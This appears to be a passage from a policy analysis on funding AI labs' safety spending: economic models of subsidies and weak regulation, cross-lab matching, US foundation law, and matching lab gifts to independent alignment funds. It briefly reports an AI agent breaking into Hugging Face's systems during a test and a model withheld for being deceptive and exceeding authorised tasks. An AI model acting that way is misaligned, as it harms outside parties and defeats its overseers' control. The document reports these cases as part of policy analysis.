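### The lab's other reasons to spend

A grant would add to several pressures that already affect a lab's safety spending. Companies that use the lab's models don't want a chatbot that insults their customers or gives them bad legal advice. The state laws described earlier add some pressure, though the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois, $1 million, is very small for a large lab.

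Concern for its reputation can lead a lab to spend far more than a grant would offer. In September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion to help defend essential services against cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That is more than six times Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Two months before the promise, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too, since the programme will bring its tools to new users.

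Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's safety survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the labs. He has an interest in saying so, but five of the nine companies did answer the survey, compared with almost none at first. The institute's index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models reached certain danger levels, so bad publicity evidently didn't stop them from doing that.

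Competition can lead a lab to invest in safety to win cautious customers, or to cut testing because a rival is about to release a better model. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears that the pressure to cut testing will be stronger and that labs will race to the bottom.

OpenAI has dropped a planned release over safety results at least once. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

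OpenAI accepted that delay without any known payment, although a few weeks' delay could cost a large lab more than a foundation would offer. The company had commercial reasons to hold back a model that goes beyond its instructions, especially so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. The decision also depended on what the tests found. A grant for safety spending could have funded more tests, but OpenAI would have received the same amount if it had ignored the results.

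### A model in which subsidies work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run their chatbots. The lab first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each business then bargains with the lab over the price of access, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes for customers.

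Accidents cost the businesses money. Safety training makes accidents rarer, but each additional batch of data helps less. Tsoy writes a business's cost per unit of sales as a + b/n^β, where a is the cost that remains with perfect training, b is how expensive a lack of training is, n is the effective amount of safety training, and β is how fast training reduces accidents. A given amount of the lab's data adds less to n than the same amount of the business's own data, because it is less relevant to the business's task.

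Each business adds training until another batch would cost more than it saves. Its target level is therefore (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of training data and A is how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs. If β is 1, a 25% subsidy on data raises the target by about 15%.

However, a subsidy for the lab may achieve nothing. Suppose each business wants 100 units of training, of which the lab supplies 40 and the business adds 60. If a subsidy leads the lab to supply 60, the business will add only 40. A certifier would correctly report that the lab had increased its safety work by 50%, but the travel agency's chatbot would be no safer than before.

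The subsidy does improve safety when the lab supplies so much training that the businesses add none. Tsoy finds this more likely when the lab has many customers, because the same training helps all of them. The lab still tends to invest less than would be best for the industry, because it receives only part of the benefit through higher fees. The businesses would gain from jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains separately.

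Audits and fines also raise safety in the model. They cost the government only the expense of administration, but the lab and its customers earn less, and very strict rules could drive the lab out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at public expense. A government that wanted to save money would therefore prefer audits, if they worked perfectly, as Tsoy assumes.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. A customer such as a travel agency can teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't do much about an AI that might help build a weapon or escape human control. The lab has to do nearly all the work on those risks, so customers are less likely to cut back on their own safety work when the lab does more. Customers also have less reason to pay for protection when most of the harm would fall on other people. Both points strengthen the case for outside money, though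 Tsoy's equations don't establish either one.

### A model in which weak rules backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a less comfortable result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which considers one lab and one specialist company that adapts the lab's model. The lab chooses an initial level of safety, the specialist raises it, and they share revenue that grows with the final level. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so two moderate improvements cost less than one large one adding up to the same gain.

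In their simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no rules, each improves safety by 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum.

| Rule | Lab's improvement | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
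| Lab must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A legal minimum of 0.49 makes the product less safe, even though its safety was above 0.49 without the minimum. The lab now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the lab does, so it does no safety work and saves the money. The specialist pays for the whole improvement, barely breaks even, and stops at 0.49.

Strict rules on both companies double the safety level and raise each company's profit by a third. Without the rules, each company would like the other to do more but couldn't trust a promise to do so. The rules make those promises credible, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

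Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model, where a minimum below what the businesses already do has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues show that backfiring occurs across a wide range of their games, but it may depend on a lab being able to shift nearly all the work onto a single partner.

If a funder paid customers or outside testers to meet a modest standard of 0.49, the lab could leave the work to them. A condition on the lab's own spending avoids this problem, and it would work best alongside legal duties for the companies that adapt the lab's models. However, neither paper models a payment that a lab can refuse, and a lab would refuse the payment if it expected to lose from the condition.

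### If each lab matched the others

Labs could also make their safety spending depend on one another's. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, analysed a group in which each member first announces how much they will add for every dollar the others give to a shared cause, and then decides how much to give.

Suppose two labs each get 60 cents of benefit from every dollar that either spends on safety research they can both use. Neither will spend a dollar alone, because it would lose 40 cents. If each promises to match the other 1:1, a dollar from one lab produces two dollars of research, worth $1.20 to each. Each lab spends one dollar, so each gains 20 cents.

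In general, a lab at least breaks even on a dollar it spends when v(1 + b) is at least 1, where v is the lab's benefit from each dollar of research and b is the total that the other labs add for each dollar it spends. If five labs all matched one another 1:1, a dollar from one lab would lead to five dollars of research, so each lab would break even if it valued a dollar of research at only 20 cents.

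Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, showed that when two parties choose the rates at which they subsidise each other's contributions, they settle on rates that produce an efficient total. He also found that without such subsidies, the total is lower when the parties contribute in turn than when they contribute simultaneously, because the first can commit to giving little and leave the rest to the other. A lab could similarly announce a small safety budget early and leave the rest of the spending to its rivals.

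These results depend on promises being binding, on each party knowing how much the others value the research, and on the research helping everyone. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would meet the last condition, but tests of one lab's unreleased model mostly help that lab. Each lab would also have to check its rivals' spending, so the certifier described earlier would be more useful here than in a grant to a single lab. A funder could pay the certifier and hold the promised matches in escrow, and would then need much less money of its own.

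Competition authorities might examine such an agreement. Felstead identifies four concerns about joint safety work: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. A promise to spend at least $130 million on safety seems fairly unlikely to raise the first three. A promise to give safety a quarter of all computing is riskier, because it leaves less computing for products and could look like an agreement to limit output. Budgets and computing figures are also sensitive, so the certifier should tell rivals only whether each lab has met its promise.

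US authorities had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. Anthropic asked regulators that year to say what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that uncertainty can put labs off cooperating even if the legal risk is small.

### Whether the money would do harm

If a grant pays for safety work the lab had already planned, the lab has more money for everything else, including building more capable models. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, by the earlier estimate, and an extra $10 million would have added about 0.2%. That would have done little damage, though it would also have done little for safety. The funder can limit the problem by paying only for safety spending above a baseline and requiring the lab to spend the grant itself on safety.

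A baseline can favour labs that have neglected safety. If one lab has long spent $100 million a year and another raises its spending from $10 million to $40 million, a grant of 25% of the increase pays the second lab $7.5 million and the first lab nothing. Although this looks unfair, the second lab's extra $30 million may do more good, because a careless lab can cause a catastrophe whatever its rivals do. The greater risk is that labs learn to delay safety spending until they are offered a grant. Even basing the baseline on a past year wouldn't prevent this if labs expected a second scheme.

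A lab could also value a grant mainly for the publicity. Other donors took a grant from Kresge as a sign that a charity was sound, and a grant from a respected AI safety funder might likewise reassure customers and regulators about a lab. The contract could forbid the lab from advertising the grant as an endorsement and require it to publish the certificate in full. But if publicity matters more to a large lab than $15 million, most of the grant's effect on the lab comes from the certificate, and a funder could offer to pay for the certification alone, which would cost about $1 million.

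Money given to a lab can't also go to independent researchers. The $160 million that might persuade one large lab would support Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, for more than four years at the rate Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, argues that the scarce resource is people who can find and check good projects. It says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. If that is right, one large grant to a lab might not take much away from other projects, provided it didn't use too much of the grantmakers' time.

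The added spending could still draw researchers away from other safety work. A lab that adds $30 million of safety spending at $1 million per researcher might hire 30 researchers, and some would come from the nonprofits and universities that study labs from outside. The lab's certified spending would rise by the full $30 million even if the total number of safety researchers stayed the same.

### What US law allows

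US private foundations can give money to a company, but only for a charitable purpose. Section 4945 of the tax code requires the foundation to investigate the company beforehand, sign a written agreement, collect reports on how the company spent the money, and report to the IRS. If it doesn't, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant. The company must keep the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes. Stricter rules against self-dealing apply if the foundation's managers, main donors and their families together control more than 35% of the company's votes.

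The lab therefore couldn't treat the grant as a bonus. It would have to spend the money on work that benefits the public, such as research it publishes, and not mainly on improving a product.

A grant must be larger if the lab has to spend it on more safety research. The example lab needs at least $12 million of value to add $30 million of its own. It values restricted money at 60 cents on the dollar, so a restricted grant of $15 million is worth only $9 million to it, and it would need a grant of $20 million. The funder pays more than with an unrestricted grant, but total safety spending rises by $50 million instead of $30 million.

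Donors who pay with their own money, or through an ordinary company, avoid most of these rules but get no tax deduction. A funder can also invest. Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity as well as making grants, and has promised future equity from those investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). But a funder that owned shares in a lab would profit from the lab's growth, so it would no longer be a neutral judge of whether the lab had met a safety condition.

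The best-known philanthropic grant to what is now a frontier lab came before these limits applied. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. The grant was for general support and had no spending target for safety. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work.

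Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money itself. OpenAI's founders had already announced $1 billion in pledges, so $10 million a year was unlikely to change its budget. The board seat gave Open Philanthropy a say in decisions that a spending target would not have covered. But the seat depended on OpenAI's goodwill and structure, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm two years later. A funder that wants influence over a lab's decisions might still prefer a board seat to a matching grant, though it would then be checking the spending of a company it helped to run.

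### Matching what labs give to independent research

A funder could avoid many of these problems by matching what a lab pays to outside researchers. The lab would give money to an independent research fund, and the funder would add its match to the same fund. As in an ordinary challenge grant, the matched money would pass between separate organizations, which makes it easy to check, but the lab would be the donor rather than the recipient.

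The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is a natural candidate. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and has since grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £12 million in new money. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60 projects after expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed them.

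OpenAI accepted terms that would suit a matching scheme. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project didn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The money lets the project fund more of the proposals its reviewers have already approved. An outside charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant.

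The AI Safety Fund is less independent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic funders, including Jaan Tallinn, and it raised over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by the same four companies, then took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has since given more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. One recipient is Apollo Research, which also assesses OpenAI's models. A funder should probably not match payments into a fund that the donors' association controls.

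A funder could match each dollar that OpenAI gives the Alignment Project above its previous $7.5 million. If OpenAI gave $20 million, the funder would add $12.5 million and the project would receive $32.5 million. A bank transfer and the project's receipt would prove the payment, so certification would cost almost nothing, and nobody would have to decide which of the lab's computing jobs count as safety research. The funder's money would also go to research that the public can benefit from, which avoids the difficulty of a foundation paying a company.

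Only cash should count as safety spending. The Alignment Project also offers some researchers computing time, but a lab or cloud company could put a high price on computing time it would otherwise leave idle.

The lab receives none of the match, so the offer can only influence a lab that cares about the research or about the credit for funding it. Charities have offered donors similar matches by post, with mixed results. OpenAI gave its $7.5 million without any known match, and it might have given more the next year anyway. If the funder would have given its own $12.5 million to the Alignment Project in any case, the match adds only whatever extra the lab gives because of it.

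These funds can't yet absorb very large sums. The Alignment Project usually gives £50,000 to £1 million per project. Even at £1 million each, funding all 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down would have cost about £41 million, and some presumably weren't worth funding. A match of a few tens of millions of dollars would be large for the Alignment Project but small for the labs paying into it.

The money would also buy different research. OpenAI argues that labs are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but that independent teams are at no such disadvantage in theoretical and more exploratory work. The Alignment Project's grants fund this second kind of work, with projects in learning theory, economics and cognitive science. These projects might produce ideas that a lab would never have tried, but they wouldn't put more engineers on monitoring the lab's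 own agents or give its testers more time before a release.

A lab could even take the donation from its own safety budget. If OpenAI gave $20 million to the Alignment Project and spent $20 million less on safety internally, the funder would still owe its $12.5 million. The contract could require the lab to maintain its internal spending, but the funder would then need someone to certify that spending after all. It would be cheaper to have an accountant confirm each year that the lab's safety teams had not shrunk, but this would miss a lab that gave the same staff less computing power.
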